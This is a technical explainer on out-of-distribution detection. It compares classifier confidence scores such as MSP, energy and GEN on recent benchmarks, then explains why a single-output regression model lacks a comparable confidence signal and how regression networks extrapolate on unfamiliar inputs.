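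### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The results are less favourable in a recent test on near shifts. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) looked for unfamiliar images within the ImageNet validation set, where some photographs show objects from none of the 1,000 classes. One example is a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled "electric ray". Annotators confirmed 655 such images. Because they come from the same collection as the familiar images, a detector can't rely on differences in how the photographs were gathered.

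The table shows five of the eight networks tested. Each cell gives the FPR95 and then the AUROC, in per cent. ResNet50 was trained only on ImageNet-1k. ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B were first trained on a larger labelled collection, and EVA02-L was first trained without labels. DINOv3-7B was also trained without labels, and only its new last layer was trained on ImageNet-1k.

| Network | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy | GEN |
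|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 85.8 / 71.8 | 87.0 / 71.8 | 88.9 / 71.5 | 86.3 / 71.4 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 78.0 / 73.7 | 73.1 / 72.8 | 70.8 / 71.6 | 74.2 / 75.5 |
| ViT-B | 78.3 / 75.5 | 74.4 / 78.6 | 74.5 / 78.3 | 76.0 / 79.2 |
| EVA02-L | 70.5 / 74.4 | 67.8 / 72.0 | 67.2 / 68.9 | 67.0 / 77.9 |
| DINOv3-7B | 80.2 / 75.3 | 71.6 / 79.4 | 70.8 / 79.2 | 73.1 / 79.6 |

Energy had a lower FPR95 than the MSP on seven of the eight networks but a higher AUROC on only three. GEN did better than the MSP on both measures for seven networks. ResNet50, the only network without extra pre-training, was the exception for both energy's FPR95 and GEN. GEN uses only the softmax probabilities, so its results suggest that using more of them than just the largest can help as much as recovering the level of the logits.

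All these scores still accepted at least two thirds of the unfamiliar images. The best of the 21 detectors in the study had an FPR95 of 64.4%. That detector compared final-layer features with those of the training data. The study did not include ODIN, which barely improved on the baseline in Liang and colleagues' own test on held-out classes of CIFAR-100.

On easier datasets, a strong network matters more than the choice of score. Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested EVA02-L on 11 older datasets after removing images that contained familiar objects. The best score's FPR95 ranged from 0.5% to 35.7% across these datasets. Energy or GEN was the best score on three of them, though each cleaned dataset had fewer than 400 images.

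How a network was trained can change which score works best, even if its architecture stays the same. *One Model, Many Behaviors* tested 21 detectors on 56 networks and found that the type of unfamiliar data accounted for 34% of the variance in AUROC. The pairing of network and detector accounted for 21%, more than either the network or the detector alone. Many detectors did best on networks trained with the standard recipe, which their developers had probably used to test them. Newer recipes that blend training images narrowed the range of maximum logits and increased the overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. GEN lost very little on the more accurate networks. The MSP had one of the poorer average ranks.

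Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores on smaller image collections, using a convolutional network trained from scratch and a pre-trained vision transformer. They sorted the unfamiliar datasets into near, middle and far groups and found which scores statistically tied for first in each group. On the convolutional network, energy and the maximum logit were most often among the top scores for the near group. Scores based on distances and angles between final-layer features became stronger in the farther groups. On the transformer, no family of scores stood out for the near group, and the top scores for the farther groups mainly measured how much of the feature vector lay outside the directions typical of the training data.

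They link this difference to the layout of the features. The class clusters lined up closely with the class weights in the convolutional network but not in the transformer. They also trained a simple model to recommend scores based on measurements of this layout, without using any unfamiliar data. Its recommendations worked well when transferred from one convolutional network to another, but on 47 ImageNet networks they were about as good as a random selection of the same size.

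A new formula may also make no difference when the network's outputs for unfamiliar inputs resemble those for familiar ones. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) trained a classifier to recognise four diseases and healthy leaves in photographs of apple trees, then tested it on cars, textures and flowers. The table gives AUROCs as percentages.

| Method | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
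| MSP | 48.2 | 77.5 | 41.5 |
| Energy, same network | 51.6 | 77.7 | 40.4 |
| Separate yes-or-no output per class | 75.1 | 84.4 | 79.4 |
| Energy after fine-tuning on outliers | 93.8 | 94.2 | 95.2 |

Both scores were at about chance on cars and below it on flowers. The third row comes from a network retrained with five independent probabilities instead of the softmax. The retraining used no unfamiliar data and did not reduce accuracy. With independent outputs, adding a constant to every logit changes the loss, so training has to fix the overall level of the logits as well as the differences between them. That may explain the improvement, but this is a single small study, and the retraining could also have changed the features.

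### Catching errors as well as unfamiliar inputs

In practice, a detector often has to reject both unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers on familiar ones, a task called selective classification with out-of-distribution data. A score that is better at rejecting one can be worse at rejecting the other.

The dog with two possible breeds shows why. Its energy is −10.72, which correctly indicates a familiar input, but the classifier has no basis for choosing between the breeds, so its label has at best an even chance of being right. A clear photograph with a logit of 10 for one breed and 0 for everything else has an energy of −10.04. The energy score therefore rates the ambiguous photograph as more familiar, while the MSP falls from 0.96 for the clear photograph to 0.49 for the ambiguous one.

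Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found the same pattern. Scores based on probabilities, including the MSP and GEN, caught errors best on both types of network, even where energy and the maximum logit detected near shifts better. *VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026) traces the general observation to Xia and Bouganis, who noted that many detectors that improve on the MSP at detecting out-of-distribution inputs are worse at separating correct from incorrect predictions. Xia and Bouganis proposed keeping the softmax score and supplementing it with other information.

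*One Model, Many Behaviors* measured the trade-off by comparing the MSP with two detectors that use a network's internal activations. KNN measures the distance to the nearest training features, and GRAM checks for unusual patterns of activation across several layers. The table gives AUROCs in per cent, averaged over the 56 networks and four types of unfamiliar data.

| Comparison | MSP | KNN | GRAM |
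|---|---|---|---|
| Correct against incorrect familiar predictions | 84.8 | 63.2 | 50.0 |
| Correct familiar predictions against unfamiliar inputs | 90.7 | 89.1 | 89.7 |
| Incorrect familiar predictions against unfamiliar inputs | 67.7 | 84.0 | 89.7 |

An ordinary OOD test combines the last two rows in proportion to the classifier's accuracy. At 75% accuracy, the MSP would score 0.75 × 90.7 + 0.25 × 67.7, or about 85%, while KNN would score about 88% and GRAM about 90%. The MSP comes last because it gives low scores to familiar images that the classifier gets wrong.

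If the aim is to accept only correct predictions, the relevant test instead combines the first two rows, weighted by the shares of errors and unfamiliar inputs among the inputs to be rejected. The MSP has the highest average in both rows, so it ranks first whatever the weights, though the ranking could differ for a particular network or type of shift. With equal numbers of errors and unfamiliar inputs, the MSP would score about 88%, KNN 76% and GRAM 70%.

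## Why does a single real-valued output contain no comparable confidence?

The classifier scores all use information that the predicted label leaves out, such as the gap between the top logit and the others. A plain regression model outputs only its prediction, so its output contains no extra information to measure. *MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026), a benchmark of detectors for networks that predict the properties of materials, notes that a regression model gives "little to no signal that it is extrapolating".

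### Equal predictions give equal scores

Suppose the animal classifier labels two photographs "cat", one with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 and the other with 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. The label depends only on which probability is largest, so the probabilities can vary a great deal without changing it, and the MSP measures that variation.

Now suppose the house-price model predicts 412,000 dollars for an ordinary family house and also for a converted lighthouse unlike anything in its training data. Any score $s$ that uses only the prediction $f(x)$ must treat the two buildings alike:

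$$f(a) = f(b) \;\Rightarrow\; s(f(a)) = s(f(b))$$

This holds for any formula, including one that another network has learned. In *Beyond the Norms*, a paper on detecting errors in regression models, Altieri, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) write that "a single regressor output is not sufficient to evaluate the model uncertainty". They note that researchers therefore usually add an estimated distribution or a prediction interval.

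Strictly, the same reasoning applies to classifiers, since two photographs with identical logits also get identical scores. But cross-entropy is low only when the correct class has a clear lead, so after training, familiar photographs rarely have nearly equal logits, and an unfamiliar photograph that does have them stands out. Squared error instead pulls each prediction towards that house's sale price, which spreads familiar predictions over the whole range of ordinary prices. The lighthouse's predicted price of 412,000 dollars is therefore close to many correct predictions.

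If a model's predictions have the same distribution for unfamiliar inputs as for familiar ones, any score computed from the prediction alone has an AUROC of exactly 50%. Suppose four familiar houses and four unfamiliar ones both get predictions of 200,000, 300,000, 400,000 and 500,000 dollars, and the score is the predicted price. The familiar house scores higher in six of the 16 pairs, lower in six and the same in four. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 50%. Any other formula would give the same result, because it would turn both sets of prices into the same set of scores. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* gives 50% as the expected AUROC for a system that cannot capture epistemic uncertainty at all.

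In practice, the two spreads will seldom match exactly. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the shares of familiar and unfamiliar predictions that fall within any one set of prices. The AUROC of a score that uses only the prediction can then be at most

$$1 - \frac{(1-\delta)^2}{2}$$

If no set of prices contains 10 percentage points more of one group than of the other, this limit is 59.5%. If $\delta$ is 0.5, the limit is 87.5%. But reaching the limit requires knowing which prices the model will predict for the unfamiliar houses. For example, if the model predicted exactly 400,000 dollars for each, a detector could catch them all by flagging predictions of almost exactly that amount, but nobody would choose that rule without first seeing the unfamiliar houses.

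### Predictions outside the usual range

A range check needs no such knowledge, because a user can set its limits with familiar data alone. If the houses in the training data sold for between 90,000 and 1.2 million dollars, the check would flag a prediction of 7 million or −40,000 as suspicious, whatever produced it. The same idea works for a gap within the range. If the training data contained only small flats and mansions, a prediction halfway between their prices would also be unusual.

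Some regression benchmarks favour a range check. *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (2025) builds three test sets, including one from Californian house prices, by splitting the examples according to the target value. Suppose houses below 300,000 dollars are familiar and those above are unfamiliar. If a model extrapolated perfectly, its predicted prices alone would separate the two groups with an AUROC of 100%. If its predictions never rose above 300,000 dollars, the range check would detect none of the unfamiliar houses. The paper's own detector does not depend on how well the model extrapolates, because it uses the input features instead of the prediction.

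A range check also doesn't measure whether a prediction is trustworthy. It flags a correct prediction for a house that sells for a record price, and it passes a badly wrong prediction for the lighthouse if the number falls within the usual range. How often the check helps depends on what regression networks predict on out-of-distribution inputs, which this section has not yet covered.

### The distribution that squared error implies

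A classifier's logits are plain numbers until the softmax converts them to probabilities. For a regression model, squared error also corresponds to a probability distribution, but that distribution doesn't help detect out-of-distribution inputs.

Suppose the sale prices of houses with inputs $x$ follow a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, centred on the prediction $f(x)$ with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The probability density of a price $y$ is then

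$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}} \exp\left(-\frac{(y - f(x))^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The counterpart of cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of this density:

$$-\log p(y \mid x) = \frac{(y - f(x))^2}{2\sigma^2} + \log\left(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}\right)$$

If $\sigma$ is the same for every house, the second term is a constant and the first is the squared error times a constant. Minimising the squared error therefore gives the same predictions as fitting a bell curve of fixed width.

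The closest counterpart of the MSP is the height of this curve at its peak, where $y = f(x)$:

$$\max_y \, p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

Neither $x$ nor $f(x)$ appears on the right-hand side, so the peak is equally high for every input, including the family house and the lighthouse. The entropy of the curve, $\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi e \sigma^2)$, is also constant. A user can estimate $\sigma$ afterwards from the model's errors on held-out houses, but this gives only one number for the whole model.

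This result doesn't depend on the bell curve. Minimising the absolute error instead of the squared error corresponds to a curve with a sharper peak, again of fixed width. In general, if a loss depends only on the difference $y - f(x)$ and corresponds to a probability distribution, that distribution has a fixed shape, and the prediction only changes its position on the price axis.

Class probabilities differ because their centre and spread are linked. For a yes-or-no question with a probability $p$ of "yes", the variance is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. The number that gives the answer also gives the spread. A bell curve can have any width at any centre, and a plain regression model outputs only the centre. (It can learn to output a width as well, but then it no longer has a single output.)

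Altieri and colleagues study a related task in which the user wants a warning whenever the prediction is likely to be wrong by more than a tolerance $\epsilon$. The best possible detector flags an input if the probability of such an error exceeds a threshold $\gamma$. They remark that this rule becomes trivial if the probability is the same for every input. This happens with a bell curve of fixed width. If the standard deviation is 20,000 dollars, for example, every house has a 13.4% chance of an error above 30,000 dollars, so a 10% threshold would flag every house and a 20% threshold would flag none.

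Real errors vary more than the fixed-width curve allows. In an example from the paper, the error at $x$ has a mean $b(x)$, the model's systematic mistake there, and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ from noise in the target. For the lighthouse, $b(x)$ might be several hundred thousand dollars. Using the fixed-width curve means setting $b(x)$ to zero and $\sigma(x)$ to a constant, which leaves out both quantities a detector would need.

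### Units and complete ignorance

Even if the width did vary from house to house, the peak density would be harder to interpret than an MSP, because it depends on the units of price, while an MSP has no units. With a standard deviation of 20 thousand dollars, the peak is about 0.020 per thousand dollars, which is the same as 0.000020 per dollar or 20 per million dollars. The last figure can exceed 1 because a density is not a probability. A density must be multiplied by a width to give a probability, such as the probability that the price falls within a given thousand dollars.

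Changing dollars to thousands of dollars multiplies every density by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ranking or the AUROC, but changing to logarithms does. Suppose a model predicts the logarithm of the price, as *Dive into Deep Learning* suggests, with a standard deviation of 0.05. On the logarithmic scale, the peak density is 7.98 for every house. In dollars, the standard deviation is about 5% of the price, or 10,000 dollars for a house predicted at 200,000 and 40,000 dollars for one predicted at 800,000. The density at the predicted price is then 0.040 per thousand dollars for the first house and 0.010 for the second. The model now seems four times as "confident" about the cheaper house, although the model hasn't changed. This ranks houses only by predicted price, so it cannot separate the family house from the lighthouse either.

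Entropy has the same problem, because for a continuous output it depends on the units. A classifier's entropy lies between 0 and $\log K$ for $K$ classes. For the bell curve with a width of 20 thousand dollars, the entropy is 4.41 in thousands of dollars, 11.32 in dollars and −2.49 in millions. Negative values are normal for continuous quantities. *Out-of-distribution detection for regression tasks* (2020) reports an entropy of −413 for one model's predictions on Boston housing data and 317 for another's. That paper uses entropy to detect unfamiliar inputs, but it draws 1,000 predictions for each input from a model whose weights are uncertain, while a plain regression model supplies only one.

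A classifier also has a natural way to represent complete ignorance, which is to give every class the same probability. With three classes, each gets one third, which produces the lowest possible MSP and the highest possible entropy. No such distribution exists over all real numbers. A probability distribution must total 1, but a density with the same height everywhere totals infinity if that height is above zero, and zero if the height is zero. A bell curve can always be made wider. Increasing its width from 20,000 dollars to 200,000 and then 2 million lowers the peak by a factor of ten each time, without ever reaching a lowest value.

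Limiting prices to a range makes a uniform distribution possible, but the result depends on arbitrary choices. Suppose every price must lie between 10,000 and 10 million dollars. A uniform distribution over prices puts half of the probability above about 5 million dollars, while a uniform distribution over the logarithms of prices puts half above about 316,000. Neither is obviously the right way to represent ignorance. A classifier doesn't require this choice because its list of classes is fixed before training.

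### Translating the classifier scores

Applying the formulas for classifier scores to a model with one output $z$ shows what each of them loses.

| Score | With one output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MSP, at any temperature | $e^{z/T} / e^{z/T}$ | 1 for every input |
| Entropy | $-1 \log 1$ | 0 for every input |
| GEN | $1^\gamma \times 0^\gamma$ | 0 for every input |
| Logit gap | An average over no other logits | Undefined |
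| Maximum logit | $z$ | The prediction |
| Energy | $-T \log e^{z/T}$ | Minus the prediction |

With one output, the softmax divides a number by itself. Temperature cannot change a probability that is always 1, so the first half of ODIN has no effect. The input step that Liang and colleagues added has no effect either, because the logarithm of the score is 0 for every input and its gradient is therefore zero:

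$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}(0) = x$$

Every input then has a score of 1, every pair ties, and the AUROC is 50% for any temperature and step size.

The energy score does vary between inputs, but only because it is the prediction with its sign reversed. High energy is supposed to indicate an unfamiliar input, so a detector using it would flag the houses with the lowest predicted prices. Which houses it flags also depends on an arbitrary sign convention. If the model expressed the same predictions as negative numbers, to represent a buyer's cost, the detector would flag the houses with the highest predicted prices.

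There is a second way to translate the energy, which gives a different answer. Liu and colleagues start from a general definition in which each possible answer $y$ has its own energy $E(x, y)$, and the energy of the input combines them all:

$$E(x) = -T \log \int e^{-E(x,y)/T} \, dy$$

For a classifier, $E(x,y)$ is minus the logit of class $y$, and the integral becomes a sum over classes. For a regression model, the natural choice is half the squared error, $(y - f(x))^2/2$. The integral then equals $\sqrt{2\pi T}$ wherever the curve is centred, so

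$$E(x) = -\frac{T}{2} \log(2\pi T)$$

At $T=1$, this is −0.92 for every input. Adding any number $c(x)$ to $E(x,y)$ would leave the implied distribution of prices unchanged, just as adding a constant to all of a classifier's logits leaves its probabilities unchanged. But squared-error training does not determine $c(x)$, and a plain regression model doesn't output it.

Yu and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their benchmark, writing that the MSP and energy "have no direct analogue for a scalar regression head". Another detector, ViM, combines a score from the logits with a measure of how far the final-layer features lie outside the directions common in the training data. They had to drop the logit score because only the feature measure makes sense for a model with one output, and that measure uses the features rather than the prediction.

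Hsu and colleagues designed Generalized ODIN for classifiers, but a regression model could also compute its prediction as a fraction $h(x)/g(x)$ and use $h(x)$ as the score. A typical photograph of any class should give a classifier one large $h_i$, whereas $h(x)$ in a model of house prices has to help produce low prices as well as high ones, so a small value might only mean that the house is cheap.

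Nobody appears to have published a version of ODIN for a regression model with a single output, though one could exist under another name. Existing extensions of ODIN keep the softmax. For example, *Efficacy of Pixel-Level OOD Detection for Semantic Segmentation* (2019) applies ODIN to networks that assign a class to every pixel in an image. These networks have thousands of outputs, but each pixel has its own softmax and MSP.

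One possible adaptation is to change the input so that it raises the prediction, whose gradient is not generally zero. But a higher predicted price does not indicate more confidence, and there is no reason to raise the prediction rather than lower it. The size of the gradient is more promising as a score, because two houses with the same predicted price can have different gradients. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (2021) makes a similar distinction for classifiers. ODIN uses gradients only to alter the input and still computes its score from the output, whereas GradNorm, the method the paper proposes, computes its score from the gradients. The equal-predictions argument doesn't rule out a gradient score for regression, but such a score would need information from inside the network.

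Detectors for regression models also tend to use information other than the model's output. *PGTuner* (2025), which uses a regression model to predict how well a search index will perform, rejects MSP-based methods as unsuitable for regression and instead measures the distance to the nearest training examples. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Monocular Depth Estimation* (Hornauer, Holzbock and Belagiannis, 2023) studies networks that estimate the distance to every point in a photograph. It lists the MSP, temperature scaling and energy as methods for classification. Its own method trains a separate decoder to reconstruct the photograph from the network's features and treats a large reconstruction error as a sign of an unfamiliar image.

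Depth estimation is a less extreme case than house prices, where the model outputs one number per input and there is no combination of values to examine. For an image of 480 by 640 pixels, a depth model predicts 307,200 depths, and two different scenes will hardly ever share all of them. The combination could be unusual even if every depth were ordinary, so a detector might be able to recognize some out-of-distribution images from the predictions alone.

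### A classifier with one logit

The hardest case for this argument is a classifier with two classes. It needs only one logit $z$, equal to the difference between the two logits of the softmax version. Its last layer computes a single weighted sum, exactly like the last layer of the house-price model, and the result can be any real number. The sigmoid function then turns it into the probability of the first class:

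$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The larger of the two class probabilities is $1/(1 + e^{-|z|})$, so thresholding the MSP is the same as thresholding the distance of $z$ from zero. This worked well for the two-class film-review classifier, which had an AUROC of 95%. A single real number can therefore contain a useful confidence signal, so regression must lack one because of what its output represents.

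The loss gives the logit its meaning. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the photographs with certain features show cats and the rest show dogs. The average cross-entropy for these photographs is

$$-q \log p - (1-q) \log (1-p)$$

Its derivative with respect to $z$ is $p - q$, so the loss is lowest when $p = q$. This means that

$$z = \log \frac{q}{1-q}$$

which is the logarithm of the odds that the photograph shows a cat. A logit of 0 means even odds, and a logit of 3 or −3 means a 95% chance of one class or the other. The position of zero and the scale are both fixed, since shifting or doubling all the logits would change the probabilities and normally raise the loss. There are no units to choose either, because odds are a ratio.

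A model trained with squared error to predict house prices does best by outputting the average sale price of houses with the same inputs. The size of its output is the predicted price, so an output of zero means a price of zero dollars. Subtracting the average price of 400,000 dollars from every target would make zero represent the average price without affecting the quality of the predictions. The distance from zero would then measure how far the predicted price is from average, so even a confident prediction of the average price would be zero.

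The classifier's label depends only on the sign of the logit, so the logit's size can indicate confidence. Two photographs with logits of 0.2 and 6 are both labelled "cat", with MSPs of 0.55 and 0.998. Training pushes the logits of familiar photographs away from zero in both directions, so few of these photographs lie in the strip between the classes. Pearce and colleagues prove that, with two classes, the region of feature space flagged as out-of-distribution is exactly a strip around the decision boundary.

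Detection works only if unfamiliar photographs land in that strip. They often produce a different spread of logits from familiar ones, because their final-layer features tend to be weaker. If the spreads were the same, the AUROC would be 50% here as well. Suppose an image's feature vector shrinks to half its length and the constant term is zero. A logit of 4 then falls to 2, and the MSP drops from 0.98 to 0.88. Now suppose the house-price model adds a constant of $400,000 to its weighted sum of features. If that sum falls from $120,000 to $60,000, the prediction falls from $520,000 to $460,000, so the same weakening that lowers the classifier's confidence only produces another ordinary price.

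Even for a classifier, a logit's distance from zero is a suitable confidence score only if positive and negative values both represent familiar classes. Shah tested five separate yes-or-no outputs on plant diseases, using 1 minus the largest "yes" probability as the OOD score. If all five logits for a photograph are −4, each output gives a 98.2% probability of "no". Each answer looks confident by its distance from zero, but the photograph's OOD score is 0.982. "No" includes everything outside the class in question, so a confident "no" can be the expected answer for an unfamiliar image.

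The choice of loss only partly explains why a single real-valued output lacks a comparable confidence score. Suppose a network learns to distinguish cats from dogs using squared error, with a target of 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The best output is $2q - 1$, where $q$ is the probability that the photograph shows a cat. This is close to 1 or −1 for clear photographs and 0 when the two animals are equally likely. The network is a regression model in its loss and last layer, yet its output's distance from zero is a usable confidence score because every training target is either 1 or −1.

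In the second example, a network with a sigmoid output learns to predict the fraction of the sky that is cloudy from satellite photographs, minimising cross-entropy with these fractions as targets. The loss is still lowest when the output matches the average target, but a logit of zero now means that half the sky is cloudy. If many training photographs show half-cloudy skies, the network will often output values near 0.5 for familiar inputs, so an output of 0.5 for a photograph of a lighthouse looks the same as a correct prediction for a half-cloudy sky.

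## What does a regression network predict on inputs unlike its training data?

A range check flags predictions outside the usual range, so it catches unfamiliar inputs only if they produce unusual predictions. A network's prediction can grow without limit as the input gets larger, but it can also drift towards the average of the training targets, where a range check would miss it.

### Weak features

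Unfamiliar images often produce weak final-layer features, which lower a classifier's confidence. In a regression model, weaker features only change the prediction to another ordinary number. Suppose the features keep their pattern but shrink to a quarter of their strength. In a classifier whose final layer has no constant terms, logits of 6, 0 and 0 become 1.5, 0 and 0, so the maximum softmax probability (MSP) falls from 0.995 to 0.691. If a regression model predicts a house price, in thousands of dollars, as 300 plus 40 times a single feature, and that feature falls from 3 to 0.75, the prediction falls from 420 to 330.

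If the features shrink to zero, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) falls to one third, the lowest value possible with three classes, while the predicted price becomes 300, which is an ordinary price.

The feature itself is no better as a warning in this example, because 0.75 is also the correct value for a familiar house worth 330,000 dollars. Yu and colleagues found a similar problem in networks that predict properties of materials, where the length of the feature vector detected unfamiliar materials no better than chance, with a mean AUROC of 50%. They suggest that the length may depend on the size of the target rather than on how familiar the input is. So features in regression networks may not reliably shrink on unfamiliar inputs.

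### Drift towards the average

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, propose that networks with high-dimensional inputs, such as images, tend towards one constant output as the inputs become less familiar. This constant is the best guess available to someone who cannot see the input. For training targets $y_1, \dots, y_N$ and a loss $L$, it is

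$$c^* = \arg\min_c \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} L(c, y_i)$$

With squared error, $c^*$ is the mean of the targets. If four houses sold for 200,000, 300,000, 400,000 and 900,000 dollars, $c^*$ is 450,000 dollars. With cross-entropy, $c^*$ is the share of each class in the training data. If the classes are equally common, this is the least confident output a classifier can give. A tendency to predict $c^*$ on unfamiliar inputs could therefore explain both why the MSP works and why a regression model's prediction gives so little sign that an input is out-of-distribution.

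To test this, Kang and colleagues trained image and text networks on eight datasets and ran them on shifted inputs, including sketches of familiar objects, blurred faces and product reviews by new users. They measured how unfamiliar each test set was by training a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data, with scores ranging from 0.5 (indistinguishable) to 1 (perfectly separated). As this score rose, the networks' outputs generally moved closer to the best constant.

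Kang and colleagues give a more detailed version of the shrinking-feature explanation. In late layers, the features of unfamiliar inputs lie increasingly outside the directions that the next layer's weights respond to, so the signal fades from layer to layer and the constant terms dominate the output. They calculated what a network would output with no signal in a late layer, and the result was close to the best constant prediction. They also analysed simplified ReLU networks mathematically and found that training leaves each layer responding mainly to one direction, especially in deep and wide networks.

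The eight datasets provide limited evidence about models with a single output. Only two had real-valued labels, and the networks trained on those two predicted a standard deviation as well as a mean. The measured distance from the best constant combined both outputs, so it could fall because the predicted standard deviation grew, even if the predicted mean did not change.

Kang and colleagues did train other networks with squared error, but these had several outputs. Each network predicted the reward for every possible answer to a classification question: 1 for the correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for choosing any particular class is

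$$\frac{1 + 9 \times (-4)}{10} = -3.5$$

As photographs of cars became noisier, the predicted rewards approached −3.5 for each class and 0 for abstaining. The system picked the answer with the highest predicted reward, so it abstained more often. This method depends on having a cautious option to compare with the others, which a model that predicts only a house price lacks.

Another weakness of the distance measure, which Kang and colleagues acknowledge, is that it is informative only if the test sets have roughly the same mix of true labels. If a set of unfamiliar houses all sold for about 450,000 dollars, a perfect model would also predict prices close to the average.

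Predictions don't always move towards the best constant. Blurring photographs of faces had that effect on a network that predicts age, but adding impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, moved its predictions away from the constant. The noisy faces had stronger features and higher predicted ages, perhaps because the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. A range check wouldn't necessarily catch these errors, since 60 is a believable age even if the person in the photograph is a young adult.

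### Flagging predictions close to the average

If predictions on unfamiliar inputs drift towards the average training target, a detector could flag predictions that are too close to it. Kang and colleagues give a reason to expect this drift, without which the rule would be hard to justify.

Suppose predicted prices for familiar houses follow a bell curve with a mean of 400,000 dollars and a standard deviation of 100,000. For unfamiliar houses, every prediction moves three quarters of the way to the mean, so the standard deviation is 25,000. Scoring houses by how far their predicted prices are from the mean gives an AUROC of 84%. But a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar houses flags only predictions within about 6,000 dollars of the mean, which catches just 20% of the unfamiliar houses. The familiar houses it wrongly flags all have predicted prices near the mean, however typical the houses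 are. If a shift moved predictions away from the mean, as impulse noise did for predicted ages, the detector would rank unfamiliar inputs as more familiar than inputs like the training data.

The drift would be easier to see in a batch than in a single prediction, which has no spread to check. A hundred predictions with a quarter of the usual spread would look suspicious, although predictions for a hundred houses on the same street might be just as close together.

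### Growth along a straight line

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, describe almost the opposite behaviour. Hein and colleagues had used the fact that ReLU networks eventually become linear along any ray from the origin, which makes a classifier almost certain. Xu and colleagues ask how soon this happens in a regression network trained with squared error. For an input $tv$, where $v$ is a fixed direction and $t$ sets the distance, they prove that a further step $h$ in the same direction changes the prediction by

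$$f\big((t+h)v\big) - f(tv) \to \beta_v h \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

The slope $\beta_v$ depends on the training data and the direction. If it isn't zero, the prediction rises or falls without limit. The gap between the actual slope and $\beta_v$ shrinks in proportion to $1/t$.

The proof covers two-layer networks of infinite width, trained in infinitely small steps. Ordinary networks of various depths and widths behaved similarly. Outside the training range, a straight line fitted their predictions with an $R^2$ above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit.

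This is the behaviour a range check needs, but the check may react late. Suppose the largest house in the training data has 300 square metres, and the model prices it at 900,000 dollars. Beyond that, the prediction rises by 2,000 dollars per square metre. If the check allows anything up to 1.2 million, it flags only houses above 450 square metres. In general, the distance an input can travel beyond the training data before the check reacts is

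$$\frac{\text{limit} - \text{prediction at the edge}}{\text{slope}}$$

A shallow slope makes this distance long, and a slope that leads back through the usual range makes it longer still.

A prediction outside the range can also be right. Xu and colleagues prove that their two-layer networks learn a linear target correctly even far from the data, if enough training examples cover every direction from the origin. Raw floor areas and ages are never negative, so housing data would not meet this condition unless someone first subtracted a typical value from each.

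Curved targets are harder to extrapolate. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained small networks to compute $x^2$ for inputs between −3 and 3. They describe a ReLU network as continuing beyond 3 roughly along the line $6x - 9$, which gives 15 instead of 16 at $x = 4$ and 27 instead of 36 at $x = 6$. A range check would flag both predictions because they exceed 9, the largest value of $x^2$ for the training inputs, although the first is nearly correct.

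Predictions from a network built from sigmoid units, whose individual outputs are bounded, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. These values are also well above 9, so a bounded prediction can still fail a range check. Predictions from networks built from GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU common in language models, usually kept growing on both sides, but in one of 15 trained networks the prediction returned to a constant on one side.

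### Which inputs each result covers

The two results are compatible because they mostly concern different changes to the input. Xu and colleagues make the input larger while keeping its direction fixed. Kang and colleagues mostly change what an image or text contains, while pixel values stay within their normal limits.

Both effects can occur in the same network. The simplified ReLU networks in the mathematical analysis by Kang and colleagues have no constant terms, so multiplying the input by 100 multiplies the output by 100. A familiar image might give an output of 2, while an unfamiliar image of similar magnitude might give 0.2. Multiplying the unfamiliar image's pixel values by 100 raises its output to 20. The analysis excludes this case by limiting the magnitude of the input.

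Rocha and colleagues also find the results compatible, but they emphasise the type of network. They expect a regression network's predictions to grow without limit if it has few inputs and no normalisation layers, and to converge to a constant if normalisation limits the activations or the input has many dimensions.

How a network extrapolates depends on its architecture, including whether it uses layer normalisation. For each input, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's activations and divides by their standard deviation. Multiplying all the activations by ten multiplies both the mean and the standard deviation by ten, so the result doesn't change. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that one such layer keeps the average prediction of infinitely wide networks within a finite bound for every input. Without one, some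 training sets lead to predictions that grow without limit. The bound depends on the training data and can lie far outside the range of the targets, so it doesn't guarantee that predictions stay near that range.

Neither the number of input dimensions nor normalisation alone determines whether predictions level off far from the training data. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) tested a transformer that predicts a function's value at a new point from 40 examples. The inputs had only ten dimensions, yet the predictions settled at finite values as the new point moved further away. Transformers usually include layer normalisation, which would explain this, but Kang and colleagues found that features also shrank in image networks without any normalisation.

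### Range checks on real tasks

In *BOOM*, Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues (2025) tested models that predict ten molecular properties, using molecules with rare property values as the unfamiliar set. Even the best model's average error was three times as large on these as on familiar molecules. The weaker models typically grouped the unfamiliar molecules together but did not predict values beyond the training range. A plot of predicted against true values therefore had an S shape, flattening at both ends. A range check would pass these predictions, even though the model might badly underestimate a record-high value.

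On a few properties, including density, some models were about as accurate on unfamiliar molecules as on familiar ones. To be that accurate on molecules whose true values fall outside the training range, a model has to predict numbers outside that range, so a range check would flag accurate predictions.

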